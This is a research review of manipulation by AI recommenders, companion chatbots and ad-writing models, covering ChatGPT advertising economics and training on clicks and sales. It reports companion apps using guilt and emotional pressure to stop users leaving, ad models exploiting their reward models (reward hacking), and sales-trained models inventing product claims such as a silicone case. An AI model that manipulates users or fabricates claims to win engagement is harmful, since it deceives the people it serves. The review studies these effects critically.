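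*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that tries to separate two reasons why a recommender might get more clicks. It may understand people better, or it may get them to consume more than they would have chosen. The benchmark first calculates each user's preferences, then trains the recommender and lets it interact with the users. It reports a "Manipulation Score" and a "Preference Shift" alongside the click-through rate. Some recommenders with high click-through rates got users to choose more documents that they had not initially favoured, rather than understanding their initial preferences better. The training data made a large difference, especially for the more powerful algorithms. This too is a simulation, although some of the data came from real services.

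Both studies treat movement away from the user's starting point as suspect, yet people often welcome it. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service, for example, may be delighted. Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising a recommender for shifts outside a "safe" range, such as the changes that would occur without interference from the system. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that, in practice, they took "natural" changes to be those that would follow from random recommendations. The paper argues that the test should be whether the user likes the change, which requires knowing her preferences about her own preferences. Keeping her tastes fixed is no solution either because, as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, a system that relied on an old profile would poorly serve a reader who became interested in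 politics for her own reasons.

Deployed systems are harder to study than simulated ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives two reasons: almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, and even when a change in users is proven, people can still disagree about whether the change harmed them.

### Do generative recommenders narrow what people see?

Feedback can also narrow the range of items a recommender offers. A user who watches a few anime clips gets more anime, clicks on some of it, and so gives the system more evidence that she likes it. Researchers often call the result an "information cocoon". Generative recommenders could plausibly make it worse. Some recommend an item by generating its semantic ID, a code, one number at a time, so a model that keeps starting with the same number would miss a whole region of the catalogue.

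Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated use in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* They compared two generative recommenders with two conventional ones on Amazon product data, with 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. A language model played each shopper, using a memory of recent choices and a profile based on a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picked one item from a recommended list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the new choices.

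The generative recommenders generally kept showing each shopper a wider range of products, and different shoppers' lists became alike more slowly. But the codes they generated still became more concentrated over the rounds. This happened more when the codes reflected which items the same people had bought than when they reflected the items' descriptions, perhaps because purchase patterns favour popular products. Larger models kept more variety.

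This is mildly reassuring about models that choose items. But the shoppers had to pick something in every round, so the simulation could not show whether they would get bored or leave. The recommenders also wrote no pitches and held no conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that can argue for whatever it offers.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

AI companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. The chatbot's replies are the product, and the companies earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with use. These apps are therefore a good place to look for generated text that prolongs engagement.

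De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, focused on the moment a user says goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and the share could exceed half among the longest ones. An operator can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

They then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o simulated the user by chatting with the companion for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a ready-made farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

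PolyBuzz did so in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31% (374 of 1,200 replies).

De Freitas and colleagues sorted these 374 replies into six tactics that they call manipulative, though whether all six are manipulative depends on the definition. They later tested five of the tactics on people in two experiments. The table combines the results.

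| Reply to the farewell | Share of the 374 replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
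| Speaks as if the user may not leave | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

The figures for messages and seconds come from an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell chosen from a short list. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, assigned at random. The reply that implied hurt was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could then end the chat or continue for up to ten minutes.

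All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was the hint, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, based on the difference between 3.60 messages and 0.23. The hint kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

The way conversation ordinarily works may explain part of that difference. "Goodbye and take care" ends an exchange, but someone told that there is one more thing has to reply to find out what it is. A harmless question would have been a useful further comparison.

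Participants' ratings of enjoyment explained none of the extra use, so they did not seem to stay because they were having a good time. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic but not the extra time, which fits people sending a short, irritated reply and then leaving. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. The person repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of them and was polite about it in 43%. One participant offered to come back after 8 p.m., although the companion had just "grabbed" their arm.

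In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. After fifteen minutes, people who received the hint expected to enjoy continuing about as much as people who received the neutral goodbye (57 and 58 out of 100), but they were more curious (68 against 52). This tactic evidently does not require a long attachment. Attachment might matter for appeals to guilt, though in the first experiment those appeals did not measurably work by making people feel guilty.

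The last column of the table comes from 1,137 people who read a short exchange with an invented app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. Needy and controlling replies greatly raised that intention, but the hint did not raise it, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that watched both engagement and cancellations would drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. These are intentions about an invented app, and the study did not follow anyone long enough to see who left.

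It also does not establish what caused the replies. A company might have written them into its instructions to the model, or training on user approval or time spent might have encouraged them. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters, so some replies may simply have reflected a character's clingy or domineering personality. The researchers found no such replies on Flourish, which shows that a companion app can do without them but not what caused them on the other apps.

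Companion apps have also led to legal disputes. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2024 CNN report on one involving Character.AI, in which a mother believes a chatbot was responsible for her son's suicide.

Some users of AI companions have reported pressure to stay that lasted for months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that followed every message with another question, asked repeatedly for proof of love, or arranged the next conversation as the user left for school. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". In the most extreme case, a character created by another user threatened suicide when a woman tried to end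 the relationship.

Several participants also said their companion had comforted them or made them less lonely, so the same conversations could contain both support and pressure. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, and they had no comparison group. Their study makes it more believable that the farewell results hold outside the laboratory, but it does not replicate those results and cannot show how common such experiences are.

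There is also evidence that companions are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

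## Why platforms have reason to make recommendations persuasive

Companion apps earn more when people keep talking. But most users of a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT pay nothing, and every answer uses computing power, so longer chats with them cost the company more. Advertising can bring in income from these chats, and how advertisers pay determines which behaviour the company profits from encouraging.

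*ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing costs in 2025. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* cites internal documents in which OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. Unlike Google or Meta, OpenAI has no older business to cover such losses.

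OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that ads would be "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). He announced them in January 2026. Storyboard18 reports that he cited the cost of infrastructure and the many users who prefer not to pay.

*Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026) mentions OpenAI's promise of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, which would be more than $80 a year for each of ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users. The latest figure, an annualised run rate of $3 billion, dates from just after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). An annualised run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so this one may reflect a holiday peak, and it still amounts to only $2.50 per user. To close the gap, OpenAI would have to show far more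 ads or make each ad worth far more to advertisers by increasing the sales it generates.

### Paying for views, clicks or sales

Advertisers can pay per thousand views, per click or per conversion, such as a sale. In the invented example below, an assistant shows an ad 10,000 times, and the prices are set so that all three methods bring in the same revenue at first.

| Version of the ad | Clicks | Sales | Income at $30 per 1,000 views | Income at $3 per click | Income at $60 per sale |
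|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 5 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Catchier headline | 150 | 5 | $300 | $450 | $300 |
| More persuasive conversation after the click | 100 | 10 | $300 | $300 | $600 |

A platform that charges for views earns $300 regardless of how the ad affects people. If it charges for clicks, it profits from a headline that attracts clicks, even if the headline leads to no additional sales. If it charges for sales, it profits from whatever gets people to buy, including what an assistant says after the click.

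A platform paid per view still has some reason to make recommendations persuasive, since advertisers who notice that their views lead to more sales will offer more for them later. But that reward arrives slowly and depends on the advertisers' own estimates. Payment per sale gives the platform an immediate measure of what each wording earns from each person, which an optimisation system needs.

Payment per sale also benefits users, because the platform gains nothing by luring people who will not buy. But, as with a flat commission, the platform earns the same $600 whether sales doubled because of better matching or a stronger pitch, and it usually keeps the money if buyers regret their purchases a month later.

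### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI moved from charging for views to optimising for sales in about six months. It first set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January: advertising should support wider access to AI, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, users control how OpenAI uses their data, and trust and user experience come before revenue. The last principle adds, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That rules out optimising for one of the measures most likely to diverge from what users want, but none of the five principles rules out optimising the ads themselves for clicks or sales.

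OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, among adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes labelled ads that appear separately from the answer, such as an ad for meal kits shown to a person researching recipes. Advertisers at first paid per thousand views. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that by late March an advertising partner was offering views for as little as $15 per thousand, a quarter of the launch price.

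On 5 May OpenAI introduced bidding per click and a self-service website where businesses could buy ads. It had also recently given advertisers tools that report what people do after clicking, such as buying or signing up. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) argues that a click can show that an ad was relevant and helped someone towards a decision, and that better measurement would make the system "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". The outcomes it lists are purchases, leads, sign-ups and other "meaningful" actions, all of which advertisers want.

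AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that by 3 August advertisers could run conversion-optimised campaigns, in which OpenAI's system looks for the clicks most likely to lead to a sale. On 31 August the company announced an annualised run rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) adds that campaigns bidding for clicks or optimised for outcomes had become the majority.

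Advertisers' doubts about whether ChatGPT ads work also gave OpenAI a strong reason to make them better at influencing what people buy. Several days before the $1 billion announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). In October, OpenAI was cutting prices and hiring from Meta, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

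In the autumn, OpenAI expanded the role of generated text and images in its advertising. On 16 September it announced AI tools for making ads and a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and can talk with users who click its ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). On 5 October it announced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture, along with wider measurement of what ads achieve (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Later that month, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI gained the authority to alter advertisers' headlines, images and links in order to make ads more relevant.

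### How the auction rewards a better pitch

When several ads could appear under an answer, an auction decides between them. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the textbook form, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The ad with the highest product wins, and the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

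Suppose one advertiser bids $5 per click for an ad with a relevance of 0.3, and another bids $3 for an ad with a relevance of 0.6. Multiplying each bid by the ad's relevance gives 1.5 and 1.8, so the lower bid wins. The winner pays 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or $2.50 per click.

This is better for users than selling the space to the highest bidder, but how much better depends on what "relevance" means. In the textbook version, it is often the predicted chance of a click. OpenAI says only that its system considers "expected relevance and outcomes". If relevance means clicks, an ad with a catchier headline counts as more relevant. The winner would cut its price from $2.50 to $2 by raising its score from 0.6 to 0.75. The loser could win with the same bid by raising its score from 0.3 to 0.4.

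The platform's interest is slightly different. In the original auction, it can expect 0.6 × $2.50, or $1.50, each time it shows the winning ad. (Real click rates are far lower than these scores, but the arithmetic is the same.) If only the winner improves its headline, the platform can expect 0.75 × $2, still $1.50. But if both ads' click rates rise by half, the price per click stays at $2.50 and the platform's income also rises by half. A platform therefore gains most by making every advertiser's copy more effective, which gives it a reason to offer writing tools to all of them.

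OpenAI still charges for clicks in its standard conversion-optimised campaigns, so an extra sale brings it money only indirectly, through advertisers' bids. If a sale is worth $60 to an advertiser and 5% of the people who click buy, a click is worth $3. If 10% buy, a click is worth $6, and competition will push bids up. OpenAI recommends that advertisers paying per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

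### Where the pressure falls

OpenAI says the model that writes ChatGPT's answers plays no part in choosing ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, then uses them to search for matching ads. A second language model, trained for the purpose, interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model can follow what a person wants over several turns, and the auction takes place afterwards.

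If the separation between answers and ads holds, the pressure to sell affects the choice of ad, its wording and the sponsored agent behind it, but not the answer above it. A good answer can still make the ad beneath it seem more credible, and the ad system may use the answer to choose the ad.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm the separation between ads and answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) argues that users have no access to the training data or process, so they could not tell if OpenAI had subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. This means a breach would be hard to detect, but it is not evidence that one has happened. The paper also questions whether advertisers will stay content with a labelled box when the chatbot's strength is its personal conversation. That concern looks stronger since Sponsored Agents arrived, although these stay in a separate conversation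 that the user must click to start.

### Past chats and memory

Reports differ on how much of a person's history ChatGPT's ad system uses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote on 31 August that ads depended on the current topic, rough location and device, and that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it used anything more. But OpenAI's February announcement listed past chats among the things it matched ads to.

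The personalisation of ads in ChatGPT seems to depend partly on where the user is. Late in August OpenAI began showing ads in 31 European countries, as it had announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The user version of *Ads in ChatGPT*, updated in late October, says personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Elsewhere, the system may use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads if personalisation and the memory setting are both on. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads, based on the current conversation and basic details such as language and general location.

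Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, which keeps them from reading users' chats. This does little to limit persuasion, because the company that holds the chats also chooses the ad and can now edit it.

Users can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer free messages and no image generation. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or beside conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

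### Other companies

Google said in mid-January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). It does show ads with the AI-written summaries in its search engine, and uses both the search query and the summary's text when it serves them (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, and has trained a model to write ad text.

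Amazon has an incentive to make its assistant's recommendations persuasive even without an outside advertiser, because the assistant works inside Amazon's own shop, where the company profits from sales. Amazon already judges the assistant by the additional orders it generates.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has declined to carry ads and mocked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026. Principle may well be part of the reason, but so is its business. Battelle describes Anthropic as dominant in AI for work, a market where users or their employers pay. Subscriptions give a company less reason to promote other firms' products, though the company still has reason to persuade people to renew or upgrade.

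### The cost of lost trust

A company that sells advice can lose more by making its advice worse than it earns from ads. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole market, that AI platforms must convince users and advertisers that their ad marketplaces will remain unbiased in order to grow. OpenAI's advertising executives likewise put user experience first and advertisers' returns second in meetings with buyers, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.*

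At least for now, OpenAI's revenue gives it a reason to avoid sly advertising. The company has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and ads would bring in less than a tenth of that even if they earned their Cyber Monday rate all year. If sly advertising drove away a tenth of the company's other business, the loss would cancel out everything the ads bring in. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* recounts that OpenAI has put the product ahead of ads before, declaring a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and postponing advertising so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ad test had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust.

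But the argument applies only to persuasion that users notice and blame on the company. If a pitch leads someone to buy a slightly worse vacuum cleaner and she never finds out, she won't trust the platform any less. OpenAI has not explained what its trust measures include, and a survey of how people feel about ChatGPT would miss this kind of harm. An A/B test can also show extra sales within days, while a reputation may take years to decline, and by then nobody can tell which of many small changes was responsible.

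The balance would also shift if advertising revenue came anywhere near $100 billion. Fear of losing trust is a good reason to expect OpenAI to keep paid content out of its answers, where exposure would cause a scandal, but a much weaker reason to expect it to restrain the wording of labelled ads.

### Who gains when ads pay for the service

Even ads that users fully understand can leave some of them worse off, including people who never see one. Ji and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of a single company that sells access to an assistant. For each type of user, the company chooses the quality of the service *q*, the amount of advertising α (from 0 to 1) and a price. A user's benefit is

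θ × q × (1 − δα) − price,

where θ is how much she values quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users, and δ is the share of the assistant's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. Ads can do this damage by steering the advice, or by making users trust it less or hold back information. Better service costs the company more to provide, but it also makes the ads more valuable, for instance because a more capable assistant understands better what the user wants to buy.

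If the company sells only subscriptions, it offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could serve them at a profit, but a decent cheap plan would tempt its best customers to downgrade. Advertising gives the company more reason to serve these users because it can also earn ad revenue from them. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which a full load of ads makes the assistant 60% less useful.

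| Users, from least to most interested in quality | What they get once ads are allowed | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ads, no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Full ads, a more capable assistant | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some ads, a less capable assistant | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No ads, the same assistant | Worse off |

The top group loses because the plans just below it have become worse. Switching down is now less attractive, so the company can charge more for the same ad-free service. In this illustration, the keenest subscriber pays about 5% more. Across all users, the losses outweigh the gains and total surplus falls by about a sixth, although the company's extra profit exceeds that loss.

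Capping ads can serve users better than banning them. In another illustration, where ads destroy up to 90% of usefulness but also earn more, users' total surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. Under the cap, the company still has ad money to spend on service, but its ads do less damage. With the numbers in the first illustration, however, a cap slightly below the maximum would hurt users overall, because some of those who depend on ads would lose their service.

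In the model, cheaper computing leads the company to improve the service and show fewer ads. Total advertising revenue can still rise, because each remaining ad accompanies a better and more commercially useful conversation.

These results assume a monopoly, and rivals might prevent the rise in ad-free prices. They also assume that subscriptions alone could keep the company in business, which OpenAI's expected losses make uncertain. The most generous assumption is that users know how much the ads have worsened the advice and choose their plan accordingly. Someone who mistakes a sponsored suggestion for a neutral one will overrate the free plan, and she could be worse off even if her group is better off in the model.

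## Training a model on clicks, sales and approval

A platform that earns more when people click or buy can train a language model on its records of which wording led them to do so. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, expected that click-through rates could make such training fast. Meta tested a model of this kind on Facebook in 2024.

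### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Meta's website for advertisers has a feature called Text Generation. An advertiser writes a line such as "Come visit the bookstore today", and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can pick up to five, and Meta's delivery system then favours whichever performs best. The first model behind this feature, released in November 2023, learned to imitate rewrites that followed instructions such as "make actionable". Its training data did not include whether an ad had worked.

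*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier model's replacement, AdLlama. The training method, called reinforcement learning with performance feedback, first trains a reward model to predict which of two texts will get more clicks, then trains the writing model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly.

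The data came from an older feature that let advertisers try several human-written texts in the same ad. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in click-through rate to the words. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 impressions and built about 7 million pairs, each matching a better-performing text with a worse-performing one. The attribution may be imperfect because the feature showed better-performing texts more often instead of showing them all at random.

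The reward model gives each text a score, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to build a ranking from pairwise contests, turns two scores into a probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. The first text's chance rises to 62% if it scores 0.5 higher and to 88% if it scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners receive high probabilities. Only the gap between scores matters, so the model doesn't have to learn that restaurant ads get more clicks than ads for houses. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

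The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% expected by chance. That accuracy is too low to decide between two particular ads, but it can still be useful in training, which adds up small preferences over a very large number of texts.

In the second step, the writing model produces an ad text *y* for a request *x*, and training maximises the average of

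r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the model it started as. Penalising this divergence discourages the model from drifting into strange language that happens to score well. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write longer and longer ads. β sets the weight of the KL penalty and α sets the weight of the length penalty. If α were 0.01, a rewrite that gained 0.5 in score but added 20 tokens would lose 0.2 of that gain.

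The penalties did not fully solve the problem. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, because the writing model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version saved earlier in training, using a small round of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data. These checks can catch badly written ads but could easily miss misleading ones that read well.

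### What the Facebook test measured

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks from 16 February 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), which means roughly 3.3% of impressions led to a click instead of 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

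Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though they did not create more ads overall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions may also explain part of the higher CTR, because they gave the delivery system more to choose from.

The paper calls click-through rate (CTR) a proxy for the real goal, conversions per impression, which was not used because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Conversion is an uncertain guide to whether buyers benefit, so the training target was two steps away from user welfare. The test measured no outcome for the people who saw the ads, such as whether they bought anything, whether the ad had described it accurately or whether they were satisfied. Advertisers approve each text, which provides some protection against false claims, but they have an interest in making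 the sale.

AdLlama's reward came from the combined clicks of everyone who saw an ad, so it learned to write ads that work on average rather than ads tailored to individuals.

### From clicks to conversions

Later systems go beyond short texts, and some go beyond clicks. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) describes a method for editing advertising images. Its developers extracted 51 visual attributes from more than 550,000 online ads, found 28 that affect click-through rate, and trained a model to suggest changes to those attributes.

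Bu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGen*, trained a model that plans video ads for TikTok. To collect cleaner data than ordinary ad delivery provides, they made twelve videos for each product and showed them to users at random. They then trained a reward model to score the video with the most clicks higher than the one with the fewest, which it did correctly 60.85% of the time. In live tests, the trained system had a 2.72% higher click-through rate and 2.63% more conversions per click than its earlier version.

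Bu and colleagues recognised that a video can perform well and still be clickbait, so they added a second reward model trained on human judgements of quality. It matched human reviewers' judgements on 69.5% of pairs but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so quality as reviewers judged it was only weakly related to clicks. Training on both rewards kept nearly all of the predicted gain in performance and improved predicted quality, though these predictions came from the same two reward models used in training.

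Baidu, the Chinese search company, found a harsher trade-off when it trained a model to write search ads. In *RELATE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put predicted conversions per impression directly into the reward. They added the reward's parts one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps.

| What the reward included | Predicted conversions per impression | Score for correctness, relevance and low risk |
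|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above plus varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The above plus correctness, relevance and low risk | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| The same goals, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversion more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the text less accurate, less relevant or riskier, though the scores do not show which. Adding accuracy, relevance and safety to the reward restored them, but the final system had less than half the predicted conversion rate of the model trained without them. Baidu deployed the final system, and in live use it still raised conversions per impression by 9.19% over an older production model. It also passed the company's compliance checks 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the older model.

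This comparison is probably the most direct evidence from industry that training a model can make it less honest if it is rewarded only for sales. However, software generated both the quality scores and the conversion predictions in the table, and Wang and colleagues did not report how buyers fared.

A company can optimise the text a model writes without retraining the model. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this. The writing model produces five alternatives to a human-written message, and a second model, trained on past A/B tests, ranks them. The writing model then identifies what the better ones have in common and writes five more. After human review, the best candidates go into a live test.

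One such test sent 50 versions of a promotional email, ten written by people and forty by the system, to 5.1 million people. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions. Part of that margin presumably comes from having forty attempts instead of ten. The version the ranking model ranked first finished 43rd, and the model had ranked the eventual winner only 19th. Meta had little ability to predict which email would do best, but it found a much more effective one because it could easily generate candidates and test them on millions of people. Lee and colleagues report opens and similar engagement, but not conversions.

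An ad's wording can also change how much a seller can charge. In *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs*, Barro, Stradi and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the ad and use a second to estimate the chance of a sale at each price. The system then usually chooses the price with the highest expected revenue. They cite a 2010 field experiment in which a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points.

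Suppose a plain description sells a lamp to 30% of visitors at $40, and a warmer one sells it to 30% at $50. The conversion rate is the same, but each buyer pays $10 more for the same lamp. Barro and colleagues have tested their method of training ad text only on simulated demand. In the simulator they built from real marketplace listings, it raised expected revenue by 5.81%.

### Sales pitches for simulated buyers

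None of these studies checked independently whether training a model for sales makes it more likely to deceive buyers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this effect directly by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning in elections and posting about news on social media.

In the sales task, a model received descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and wrote two one-paragraph pitches for each product, with an instruction to stay true to the description. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 shoppers, who read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The shoppers' characters came from a collection of short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

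El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on the shoppers' feedback. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the pitch most shoppers chose and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the shoppers wrote about the pitches, which may help it learn why they preferred one. El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and used GPT-4o to flag pitches that might count as deceptive under American consumer law.

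| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

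The paper's abstract states that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the table shows that these figures come from different ways of training Llama. The 6.3% increase came from rejection fine-tuning, where flagged pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback. The "increase in sales" is also a win rate in contests where every shopper had to buy one of the two products, so it doesn't show that anyone bought more. The abstract's election figures likewise combine a gain in votes for Llama with a rise in disinformation for Qwen.

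The 14% rise is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the detector three times on each set, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole difference comes from the remaining run. Qwen's rate rose more in relative terms, even though its pitches hardly became more popular.

A second set of experiments provides better evidence. El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man with a low income who lives in a city. Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. This time, every run on the trained model's pitches gave a higher rate than any run on the untrained model's.

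The results outside sales were mixed. With the biographical audience, disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen after text feedback but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama, even though Llama's posts became more popular. Disinformation here means numbers that were not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the figure in the article was "at least 78". With the demographic audience, election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

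The study suggests that training on buyers' choices can increase false claims even when the instructions forbid them, though the increase is small and depends on the model and the audience. An increase is to be expected because the reward depended on shoppers who saw only the pitches, so an invented silicone case was as attractive to them as a real one.

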